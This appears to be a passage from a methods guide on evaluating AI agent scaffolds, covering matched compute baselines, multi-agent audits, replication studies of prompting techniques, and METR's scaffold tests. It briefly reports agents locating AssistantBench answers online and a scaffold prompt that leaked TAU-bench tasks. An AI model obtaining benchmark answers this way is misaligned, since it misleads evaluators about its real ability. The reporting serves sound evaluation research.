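Even if the scaffold in the invented claim really does raise the score by exactly 3.7 points, its design may not be responsible for the whole gain. The scaffold uses several times as many tokens as the baseline, and extra compute alone often raises a score. With more tasks or runs, testers would only get a more precise measurement of the combined effect of compute and design. To separate the two, they need a matched baseline, which is a simpler system given at least as much of a stated resource as the scaffold, such as tokens or money.

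### Splitting a gain between compute and design

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out this split for multi-agent systems, which are scaffolds where several copies of a model, or several different models, read each other's output. The arithmetic is the same for any scaffold:

total gain = (matched baseline − plain baseline) + (scaffold − matched baseline).

The first bracket is the gain the extra compute would have brought without the scaffold's design, and the second is the gain due to the design. Ideally, the matched baseline would be the best simple system that could be built with the scaffold's compute. Nobody can test every such system, so the baseline actually used may be weaker than the best one, in which case the second bracket overstates the design's contribution.

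A baseline rarely uses exactly as much compute as the scaffold. The comparison can still show whether the scaffold improves results beyond what its compute alone would achieve, depending on which system used more compute and which scored higher.

| Compute used by the simpler system | If the scaffold scores higher | If the scaffold scores the same or lower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than the scaffold | Undecided, because extra compute may explain the lead | The design adds nothing at this budget |
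| The same | The design beats this baseline | The design adds nothing at this budget |
| More than the scaffold | The design beats this baseline | Undecided, because the baseline's extra compute may explain the result |

Most papers on scaffolds fall into the top row of the middle column. The table describes true scores, so we can only draw conclusions from a measured difference if it is larger than chance could easily produce. A design that beats one baseline may still not beat a better use of the same compute.

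### Simple baselines on HumanEval

The demand for matched baselines became prominent in 2024, when a group at Princeton retested three well-known coding agents. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested LDB, LATS and Reflexion on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each agent ran the model's code on example tests. If the code failed, LDB debugged it, LATS explored alternatives and Reflexion reflected on the failure.

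The researchers compared them with three much simpler strategies. "Retry" called the model again, up to five times, if its code failed the example tests. "Warming" did the same but raised the temperature with each attempt, to make the answers more varied. "Escalation" started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after each failure.

Warming was not significantly less accurate than the best of the three agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had proposed an agent for HumanEval and compared it with any of these strategies. They concluded that it was still unclear whether debugging and reflection helped on HumanEval problems, but said both might help on harder ones.

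### The PACE audit

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the same reasoning to nine published studies of multi-agent systems, covering 516 configurations. Five of the studies compared their systems with both a single greedy pass (one answer at temperature 0) and a sampled baseline (usually the most common of several answers from the model).

These five studies contain 318 comparisons with both baselines. The multi-agent system beat the greedy pass in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it did no better than the sampled baseline.

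Only about 15 of the 53 gains had been statistically significant, so most were weak evidence even before the baseline changed. Selecting comparisons where a system beat the greedy pass also tends to select unlucky greedy passes, so some of the gains would have vanished against a second greedy pass too. A more direct result is that the sampled baseline scored higher than the greedy one in 64 of 72 cases, by 3.6 points on average when each study has equal weight.

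One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how the split works. They tested debate, in which five copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the average scores were:

| System | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| One run of the model | 67.0% |
| Vote over five separate answers | 74.7% |
| Debate between five copies | 71.5% |

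Voting on the five answers the copies gave before debating gained about 7.6 points over a single run. The debate that followed used more compute and lost about 3.1 of those points, leaving a gain of 4.5. By the rule in the table, debate added nothing on average here. Debate did beat the vote in 6 of the 14 combinations and tied in one. A single arithmetic test, where one model fell from 99% to 76%, accounts for about half of the average loss.

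Debate can lower a score because agents sometimes talk each other out of correct answers. In a simple model from *PACE*, each round turns a wrong agent right with probability a and a right agent wrong with probability b. The agents' average accuracy then moves towards

a / (a + b).

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, accuracy moves towards 67%, so debate would help agents that start at 50% and harm agents that start at 80%. Real agents don't change their minds at constant rates, but the model shows why the same design can help a weak system and harm a strong one.

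Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro.

| System | Score | Tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One greedy answer | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Vote over 16 answers | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Debate, five copies, three rounds | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| The same debate with messages from other questions | 55.0% | 19,144 |
| Mixture of agents, where copies combine earlier answers | 50.8% | 13,409 |

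A paper that compared debate only with the greedy answer could report a gain of 16 points. The vote used fewer tokens than debate and scored slightly higher, although the 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 points in favour of debate. In the fourth row, each copy read messages about unrelated questions, which lowered the score by only 1.7 points, so most of the apparent gain didn't depend on what the copies told each other. The greedy answer was also an unusually weak baseline, because 16% of its replies contained no answer the grader could read, compared with 4% in the debate.

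Across eight of the nine studies, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than sampled or resource-matched baselines, and beat them in 26% of 474 comparisons. These averages don't describe multi-agent systems in general, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the studies without a systematic search, six of the nine were sceptical audits, and one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. In another study, Jwalapuram and colleagues used the best baseline scores they had observed across several entries, and this selection inflated the baseline instead of the system under test.

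### Tests on equal budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with teams under the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends reasoning before it answers. The paper tests four models on two sets of questions that each require several facts. In its sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps and each agent passes its result to the next. The table gives average scores for this team, a debate between agents, and a single agent.

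| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens is hard to interpret. Tran and Kiela found that this limit was too small for useful reasoning in either kind of system. For Google's Gemini models, the limit is also only a guide. On one set of questions, the reported thinking-token count for Gemini 2.5 Flash was about 90 for the single agent and 84 for the sequential team, but the visible reasoning was roughly 180 and 670 tokens long.

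At higher limits the systems could stop early, and the single agent usually did. With a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, the single agent running Qwen3-30B used about 1,300 per question on one benchmark, while debate used about 4,100. The single agent scored 26.3% and debate scored 24.0%, so the single agent did at least as well with less compute.

Debate sometimes scored higher than the single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on the harder benchmark and the single agent scored 41.9%. Asking the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%. Without that third result, a reader might have credited debate with an improvement when a longer prompt could provide most of it.

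Judging by its title, *At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, September 2026) made an even stricter comparison, between one agent and a team of a planner, an agent that acts and a critic. Both used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and an automatic search improved their prompts. On 134 AlfWorld tasks, the team solved 76.9% and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that was far from statistically significant.

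Both systems could make about the same number of model calls during the search, but in the final test the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent made 18.0. Because the single agent used less compute and scored slightly lower, the test doesn't show which system would score higher with equal compute. The test was also too small to rule out a useful gain from the team. The two systems' results differed on only 16 tasks, which gives the difference in scores a standard error of 3.0 points and a 95% interval from about −4 to +7 points.

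The limit on calls also put the team at a disadvantage. The team uses more calls on each practice task, so it completed 64 practice attempts during the search, while the single agent completed 132. The search never found useful instructions for the planner or the critic. When Dylan and colleagues gave the team as many practice attempts as the single agent, and therefore more calls, both scored 73.9%. This is better evidence that the team's design added little, but it covers only one small model and one kind of team.

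### Where a scaffold's design can pay

The theoretical case for teams is strongest when the agents start with different information. Tran and Kiela's argument for single agents relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the material its sender drew on. An agent that sees everything and uses it perfectly therefore gains nothing from passing messages. The argument doesn't apply when no single agent sees everything, for example because the material is too long for one model to read.

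Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with puzzles in which each of five agents saw evidence for a wrong answer, while all the evidence together pointed to the right one. Debate solved 18.2% of the puzzles and a vote using almost as many tokens solved 1.0%, so exchanging messages helped. But guessing among the four options would have solved 25%, and a single agent with all the evidence solved 92.5%. In only 6% of the puzzles did every agent mention all its private evidence. The model's small size may partly explain the debate result, though *PACE* also cites a test of 15 models in which groups with divided information reached 30.1% and single agents with all of it reached 80.7%. Teams can help when information is already divided, but dividing it on purpose lowers accuracy.

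A single agent can also fail to make good use of what it has read. Tran and Kiela simulated this by damaging the models' written reasoning before they answered. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team, but at 70% the team was clearly better. Hiding 70% of the words also favoured the team, but deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences did not, even at the highest levels they tried. This suggests that teams could help with very long or confusing material, although the experiment didn't test long documents directly.

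Tools can produce gains that no number of extra attempts would match. On the SMFR benchmark, Jwalapuram and colleagues found that a system with specialised tools built by human experts scored 96.5%, while a vote over five answers from a model without those tools scored 57.0%. Multi-agent systems designed automatically scored between 20.2% and 63.0%, and some cost many times more. These results don't show that the expert system needed several agents. Testers would have to give a single agent the same tools to find out.

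The structure of the task matters too. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations of tool-using agents on six benchmarks. According to *PACE*, teams helped with searches for financial information that could run in parallel, but hurt performance on software and planning tasks where each step depended on the last. The benefit shrank as the single agent improved, and turned negative once that agent scored above about 45%. The simple model of debate predicts this pattern, but in Tran and Kiela's tests, single agents were ahead at 500 tokens and above even though many of their scores were below 45%.

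Only one study in the *PACE* audit, by Wunderlich and colleagues, has a positive average against sampled or matched baselines. On 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with a larger Llama model, a vote over ten answers scored 68.7%, debate 70.0% and a mixture of agents 71.4%. The researchers matched compute only roughly, by reading it off curves of score against cost, so the budgets may not have been equal. If two systems differed on 20% of the questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 1.4 points. Debate's 1.3-point lead over the vote could then easily be chance, and the mixture of agents' 2.7-point lead would be just short of significant. Even so, this result and the large gain on ARC-AGI-3 from Wang and colleagues are good reasons not to assume that a matched baseline will always remove a gain.

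Kapoor and colleagues distinguish researchers, who want to know which ideas work, from companies choosing a product, which need to know its accuracy and its price in dollars. A buyer who doesn't care which part of the system raises the score can reasonably treat the full gain as real. A matched baseline still shows that buyer what a simpler product could do for the same money. It matters more to anyone who wants to reuse the design with another model or a smaller budget, because the part of the gain that came from compute may not carry over.

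### Which resource to match

*PACE* lists six resources that a comparison can hold equal. Choosing one often leaves the others unequal.

| Resource | When to match it | What it can leave unequal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking tokens | To compare ways of reasoning | The messages and instructions that agents reread |
| Total tokens | To compare designs that use the same model | The price, if stored prompts are cheaper or the models differ |
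| Money | To choose a product | The amount of computation, since prices vary and change |
| Waiting time | When users need a quick answer | Tokens, since many attempts can run at once |
| Separate attempts | To find out whether discussion improves on voting | The tokens used in the discussion |
| Uses of tools and tests | When software can check an answer | The amount of reasoning between checks |

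An invented example in *PACE* shows that matching tokens instead of the number of agents can reverse the result. A team of three agents discusses a question for two rounds, uses 3,600 tokens and scores 70%. A vote over three separate answers uses 1,500 tokens and scores 68%, 2 points below the team. With 3,600 tokens, the vote would score about 72%, or about 2 points above the team.

The gap between attempts and tokens grows quickly with the size of a debate. If K agents talk for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

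KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The first term counts the calls, and the second counts the messages that the agents read. For five agents and three rounds, this is 15 + 40r. In the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B it came to about 22 answers, so a five-answer vote would have had less than a quarter of the debate's tokens.

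When testing whether one design is better than another, matching total tokens is usually the fairest single choice if both systems use the same model and tools. Matching money spent is better when the models differ, as in Kapoor and colleagues' escalation strategy, which saves money by trying cheap models first. Matching waiting time can favour either side, because separate attempts can run at the same time while rounds of discussion must run in sequence. None of the nine audited studies controlled waiting time. Testers should choose which resource to match before they see the scores, since choosing afterwards would be another form of selection.

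Evaluators also need to decide whether to count the compute used to develop a system. Kapoor and colleagues separate the fixed cost of designing an agent from the variable cost of each use. In one of their experiments, a search for shorter prompts cut the variable cost by 53% with similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks. That cost hardly matters for a product that handles millions of tasks, but it does matter in a fair test of a design, because a baseline may lose only because nobody tuned it.

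### A matched baseline for the invented claim

Suppose the scaffold in the invented claim uses four times as many tokens as the baseline. A matched baseline could run the plain scaffold several times on each task and submit one of the results, using at least as many tokens in total as the new scaffold. It has to pick that result without the benchmark's grader. For code, it can use the user's tests or a model's judgement, because working programs are rarely similar enough to choose between by vote.

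If this baseline scores 42%, extra compute alone adds 2 points. Subtracting them from the corrected gain of 3.7 points leaves about 1.7 points for the scaffold's design. Assuming the 2 points have no error, the 95% range for the design's contribution is about −2 to 5 points.

The 1.7-point figure depends on the prior from the previous section, which assumed a typical total gain of zero. A reader who expected the extra compute to add 2 points, and the design to add nothing on average, should centre the prior on 2 instead. The corrected total is then 4.4 points, and the design's share is 2.4. The lower figure is more cautious, and the two differ by little compared with the uncertainty in either.

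A true difference of 1.7 points between the scaffold and the matched baseline would be statistically significant only about 11% of the time with 200 tasks, five runs of each system and the same noise as before. The team would need about 3,200 tasks to raise that to 80%.

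## Rerun the claim on new tasks and models

All the corrections so far start from the team's own results, so they depend on assumptions about how lucky those results were. A rerun replaces some of these assumptions with new measurements. How much testers can learn from it depends on what they change.

### Three kinds of rerun

The simplest rerun uses the original code, tasks and model. It can show whether the team reported its result correctly, but it leaves most of the selection error in place because it keeps the tasks that happened to suit the winning variant. In the invented claim, run noise makes up only about a sixth of the variance of the five-run gain, so if picking the best of eight variants added 2.4 points, rerunning the winner on the same 200 tasks would remove about 0.4. A scaffold with a true gain of 3.6 points would still appear to gain about 5.6.

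Rerunning a paper's code also repeats any mistakes in it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold from the official repository of TAU-bench, a benchmark that includes airline customer-service tasks. The worked examples in the scaffold's prompt included actual benchmark tasks, so rerunning it would have reproduced its invalid score. The researchers found the leak only when they used a language model to search the agents' logs, after they had paid for the whole test.

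If the same code gives a different result, an unreported setting or a changed model may be responsible. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name or telling users. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, found an unexplained difference of this kind with GPT-4o. In an earlier study by Khojah and colleagues, adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the model's score on 195 programming tasks by 3.9 points, from 47.7% to 51.6%. When Rudyk and colleagues reused the tasks and prompts, the examples raised the score by only 1.3 points, from 42.3% to 43.6%. Differences between runs might explain the smaller gain, but they are too small to explain the 5.4-point drop in the score without examples.

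The second kind of rerun rebuilds the method from its published description, which tests whether the description contains everything that matters. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tried a ReAct scaffold based on LangChain, a popular programming library. The scaffold performed very poorly until METR added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran for too long. Neither feature is part of the idea of ReAct. A rebuild may therefore fail because the description leaves out an important detail, even if the idea is sound.

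The third kind tests the method on new tasks or new models. Only new tasks can remove the effect of luck in the original tasks, and checking whether the gain depends on the model the team used requires new models.

| What the testers change | What a success shows | What a failure can mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | The team reported its result correctly | A missing setting, a changed model or a lucky original run |
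| The code, rebuilt from the description | The description contains what matters | A missing detail, or an original gain that came from a bug |
| The tasks | The gain is not limited to the original tasks | Selection inflated the gain, or the new tasks are of a different kind |
| The model | The method helps more than one model | The original gain was inflated, or the new model doesn't need the method |

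If testers change the code, the tasks and the model all at once, a success is impressive, but a failure is hard to interpret because any of the changes could have caused it. With enough money, testers can change one at a time.

### How to plan a rerun

Before running anything, the testers should write down the exact claim, the baseline and the smallest gain that would matter to them. They should choose enough tasks to detect that gain rather than the reported one. For the invented claim, with five runs of each system, a rerun on about 260 tasks would have 80% power to detect a true gain of 6 points, but only about 41% power if the true gain is 3.7 points.

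Suppose the testers decide that a gain below 3 points isn't worth having. They would need about 1,000 tasks with five runs of each system. The standard error would be 1.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2.1 points on either side of the measured gain. They can decide in advance how to read it:

| Measured gain | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 points | 1.9 to 6.1 points | The scaffold helps |
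| 0.5 points | −1.6 to 2.6 points | Any gain is too small to matter |
| 1.5 points | −0.6 to 3.6 points | Undecided |

A rerun contradicts the original result only if the two gains differ by more than chance would explain. If a rerun on another 200 tasks found a gain of 2 points, it would be 4 points below the invented claim. The standard error of that difference would be 3.4 points, so the two results would be compatible. Readers often treat an undecided result like this as a failed replication.

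Nobody should have used the new tasks to develop either system, and the answers should not be online. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers in a public dataset or a paper. Both systems have to run on the new tasks, because they may be harder and lower both scores without affecting the gain.

Finally, the testers should commit to publishing the result whatever it is. Otherwise reruns are subject to the same publication bias as original claims. The bias could also favor failed reruns, since the failure of a famous method may attract more attention than another confirmation.

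### The 2024 audit of prompting techniques

A replication audit reruns several published claims under one common protocol. Vaugrante and colleagues carried out an early one in June 2024, on five claims about how the wording of a prompt changes a model's reasoning:

- **Chain-of-thought prompting** adds "Let's think step by step" to the task.
- **ExpertPrompting** tells the model to act as an expert on the subject.
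- **EmotionPrompt** adds an emotional sentence.
- **Re-Reading** states the task twice.
- **Sandbagging** is the claim that models answer worse when the user seems poorly educated, and the audit tested it by adding short user biographies.

They tested six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. Because many benchmark questions contain errors, they hand-picked 150 questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks and checked all 750.

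Almost none of the prompting methods made a significant difference in the audit. The study that introduced "Let's think step by step" had reported an average improvement of about 36%, but the average in the audit was zero. ExpertPrompting and EmotionPrompt each added about 1%, and both kinds of user biography lowered accuracy by about 1%. The exception was Re-Reading, which significantly helped both Llama 3 models but not the other four models.

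Vaugrante and colleagues took these results as support for their warning of a coming replication crisis, but the audit had too little statistical power to justify that conclusion for small gains. If a prompt changes the result on 20% of questions, a test with 150 questions can reliably detect only gains of about 10 points or more. The published statistics are also consistent with a test that ignores the pairing, which would raise that threshold. Even with all six models combined, a gain of 2.78 points from chain-of-thought prompting on NumGLUE, a set of arithmetic questions, wasn't significant. The original study of Re-Reading claimed average gains of only 2.5 to 2.9 points, so the audit could easily have missed them in the other models.

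The many comparisons create the opposite risk. Six prompts, six models and five benchmarks give 180 comparisons, of which about nine would be significant by chance if no prompt had any effect. One significant result, an 11-point drop for the larger Llama model with chain-of-thought prompting, could well be one of these. The two improvements from Re-Reading are much stronger evidence and would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

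The audit had enough power to detect a chain-of-thought gain anywhere near the original 36%. Its absence doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because both the models and the baseline had changed. Vaugrante and colleagues told every model to write its final answer after a row of hash signs, so even in the baseline a model could reason first. GPT-4o's baseline answers averaged 531 characters, far more than a short final answer needs. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledged that newer models may have learned to reason step by step by default, and that the chain-of-thought phrase might have helped models from the time of the original study. But they noted that GPT-3.5, which often didn't reason unprompted, didn't gain significantly either.

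### Reasoning inside the baseline

A later paper, *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), measured how far reasoning in the baseline can hide the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. It compared chain-of-thought prompting with two baselines. In the first, the prompt asked for only the final answer. The second forced a direct answer by writing the beginning of the answer for the model and stopping it after at most 16 more tokens.

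Many models reasoned even when asked for only the answer. Across 29 open-weight models, 43% of responses to answer-only prompts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were longer than 16 tokens. When the prompt had no instruction about showing work, as in the 2024 audit, all responses were longer than that.

The choice of baseline changed the gain several times over for Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model in the study, which ran with its built-in reasoning mode turned off. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought prompting added 2.7 points compared with requested answers and 16.0 points compared with forced ones. A simple formula explains most of the difference. If long answers score like chain-of-thought answers and short ones score like forced answers, then

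gain over requested answers = (1 − share of long answers) × gain over forced answers.

When 79% of the requested answers are long, the formula gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. It worked less well on GSM8K and failed on HotpotQA, where a long answer is often just a long name.

A model can therefore benefit greatly from written reasoning and still gain almost nothing from being asked to reason. The zero average in the 2024 audit is good evidence that the phrase had become redundant for some of the newer models, but weak evidence about whether the original gain was real. Many other studies have the same problem, since 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined did nothing to prevent reasoning in the baseline.

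For someone deciding whether to add the phrase to a prompt, the fairer baseline is the prompt they would otherwise use, since users rarely cut a model off after 16 tokens. A baseline that forces an answer shows how much the reasoning itself contributes, although the cutoff can also disturb the model's answers in other ways.

### Later audits of prompting and reasoning methods

Other tests since 2024 fit this explanation. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that chain-of-thought prompting modestly improved the average performance of models without built-in reasoning. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20 to 80% longer. *ReasonLab* (2026) compared eight prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions. Several ways of asking a model to reason gave similar small gains, which disappeared in models that reason by default.

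ExpertPrompting has continued to do badly. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, asking six models to act like experts on graduate-level questions had no consistent benefit, and accuracy sometimes fell.

The evidence on repeating the question is mixed. *ReasonLab* found no improvement, but *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports consistent gains across a range of models and benchmarks when the models don't reason, and little difference when they reason step by step. These gains and the Llama 3 results from the 2024 audit suggest that repetition can help some models that answer directly.

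Audits of training methods have found clearer cases of inflation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested models that other teams had trained further to improve their mathematical reasoning. Many of the original claims relied on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Scores from repeated runs of the same model on such small benchmarks had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Running one model on a different computing cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

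Hochlehnert and colleagues tested every model on the same software and hardware, with the best settings for each method and ten runs on each AIME competition. They included AIME 2025, which was too recent for most teams to have used during development. The table shows some of the gains over each team's starting model.

| Method | Type of training | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
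| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | +1.0 points | +2.4 points |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +8.3 points | +8.0 points |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | +10.0 points | −0.9 points |
| Oat-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | +7.3 points | +0.1 points |
| OpenThinker | Learning from worked solutions | +18.2 points | +18.7 points |

Open-RS reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement. The retest used the same starting model and one of the same benchmarks, so newer models can't explain the difference. DeepScaleR and OpenThinker kept their gains on the newer problems.

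Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute results like those of LIMR and Oat-Zero to overfitting, meaning that training or development fit the older problems too closely. This is plausible, but 30 problems are too few to establish it for any one model. Under the invented claim's assumptions, the choice of problems alone gives each gain a standard error of about 6 points, however many runs the testers make. LIMR's 10.9-point fall between the two years is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference.

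The results of these audits are more mixed than those from 2024. Some of the original gains were inflated, others have shrunk because models now do the same thing unprompted, and a few have persisted on new problems.

### METR's tests of agent scaffolds

In March 2024, METR measured how much its own scaffold work had improved GPT-4's performance. It tested its agents on 195 tasks that it had not used to develop them. The tasks came from 12 groups, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its score had levelled off.

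METR began with a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python code. It then added more tools, improved the prompts, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, a gain that METR reported as not significant.

OpenAI's post-training, the further training that teaches a new model to follow instructions and use tools, had a much larger effect. With the simple scaffold, it raised GPT-4's score by 26 points, from about 5% to 30%. METR had spent only a day or two adapting the prompt for the version without post-training, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

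The 8-point gain is stronger evidence of improvement than the label "not significant" suggests. METR gave a margin of ±6 points for each score. If the scores are treated as independent, the gain has a standard error of about 4.3 points, which puts it 1.8 standard errors from zero. Pairing the results would probably lower that error, while accounting for the groups of tasks could raise it. The result is compatible with both no gain and a gain of 15 points.

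In February 2026, METR compared its general scaffolds with two commercial ones, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Many people expected the commercial scaffolds to do better because the companies had designed them for their own models. METR measured the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It compared Claude Code with ReAct using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5. Triframe uses several copies of the model to suggest and rate actions before each step.

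METR resampled the results many times and counted how often each commercial scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly what you would expect from two equally good scaffolds. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which is some evidence that Triframe is better. Neither difference was statistically significant, which by the usual standard would require the commercial scaffold to win more than 97.5% or fewer than 2.5% of the samples.

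METR made some choices that favoured the commercial scaffolds. It looked for technical faults in tasks where they did much worse than METR's own scaffolds, and rescored correct answers that the grader had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks. It also gave Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

Other choices may have favoured METR's scaffolds. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. If those results guided the pairings, METR compared each commercial scaffold with the better of these two alternatives. Claude Code and Codex are also mainly for people who check the work as it progresses, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

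The test shows that neither commercial scaffold gave these models a large, obvious advantage on METR's tasks, but it can't rule out a moderate one. It also provides little evidence about the value of scaffolds in general, because all four scaffolds let the model use tools and work through many steps.

### More reasoning and newer releases

In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The comparison was part of a project that included 21,730 attempts at tasks across nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. Developers often assume that an agent will improve if it reasons for longer or runs in the latest version of its scaffold, and this comparison tested only the first assumption.

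The paper's abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 runs include ties. Even if none were ties, 36 fair coin tosses would produce at least 21 heads about 20% of the time, so the result is compatible with no average effect. It does show that extra reasoning does not reliably raise an agent's score, and that a gain in one combination may not carry over to another.

On the leaderboard, scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark also usually beat general ones. The specialised scaffold won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On web tasks, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in another, so a scaffold that helps one company's model may not help a rival's.

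*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive versions of Qwen Code, an open-source coding scaffold, with the same Qwen model. Each version attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice. Scores ranged from 23% to 39% and showed no significant trend across releases (rank correlation between release order and score = 0.21, p = 0.23). Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones.

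Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that the differences between releases reflect real changes rather than run-to-run noise, because the two runs agreed on 87.7% of tasks. But that level of agreement still implies noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in each release's average score. With that much noise, the scores of 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 points. The actual scores spanned 16 points, so some of the differences are probably real, but many of the smaller rises and falls could be chance.

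The same noise affects the study's conclusion that performance peaked early, at 39%, and never recovered. The 39% was the highest of 35 noisy scores, so it probably overstates that release's true performance by several points.

The lack of a trend is better evidence, but it doesn't rule out a useful improvement. With this much scatter, the test would reliably detect only a steady rise of roughly 7 points or more from the first release to the last. Each attempt was also limited to ten minutes, which may have hurt later releases because they took more steps. And the developers may have built some new features for stronger models than the one tested. The study shows that this model did not gain much from the updates, while its costs rose considerably.

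### How to tell an inflated gain from an absorbed one

Suppose the scaffold in the invented claim adds nothing to a newer model's performance. The original gain may have been inflated. It may also have been real, and the scaffold no longer helps because the new model already does what it was meant to make a model do. Testing only the new model can't distinguish these explanations. If the original model is still available, testers should also run it on the same new tasks, with and without the scaffold.

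| Gain for the original model on new tasks | Gain for the newer model on the same tasks | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the reported gain | Similar | The method helps both models |
| Close to the reported gain | Near zero | The gain was real, but the newer model doesn't need the method |
| Near zero | Near zero | The reported gain was inflated |
| Near zero | Clearly positive | The reported gain was inflated, but the method helps the newer model |

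Rudyk and colleagues did part of this by testing older and newer models together. Two worked examples added 4.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 1.2 points for GPT-4o, as we would expect if newer models had absorbed what the examples teach. But prompts that also contained examples of wrong reasoning added 3.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 3.9 for GPT-4o, and the newer Qwen model gained more from examples than the older one. With 195 tasks, chance could explain differences of this size, so the results don't show that newer models generally need less help from prompts.

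Comparing two gains takes more data than measuring one. Testers would need about 1,350 tasks, with five runs of each system, to show with 80% power that a 3.7-point gain has disappeared. This assumes that the errors of the two gains are independent. Testers may need fewer tasks because both models attempt the same ones.

A newer model can also gain little because its score is already near the maximum. If a model already solves 97% of the tasks, no scaffold can add more than 3 points. The testers can check for this ceiling effect by adding harder tasks, or by comparing the share of failures that the scaffold fixes for each model. The invented scaffold raises the score from 40% to 46%, which cuts failures by a tenth. A rise from 90% to 91% would cut them by the same share, although the gain is only one point.

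Companies withdraw older models, so testers can't always rerun a method on the original model. Open-weight models are easier to retest because anyone can keep a copy. If the original model is gone, testers can check whether a new model's baseline already includes the behaviour the method was designed to produce, as Ariel and colleagues did with written reasoning. For example, if a scaffold tells the model to check its work, they can count how often the new model does so without being told, then measure how far its score falls when they prevent it. A large fall would show that the behaviour is useful and built into the new model, but not that the original team measured its gain correctly.

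## Vary every defensible choice

A rerun on new tasks still uses one prompt, one token limit and one rule for crashed runs. If the gain depends on any of these choices, a rerun with the same settings will reproduce it without revealing that dependence. A multiverse analysis repeats the comparison under every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results.

### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

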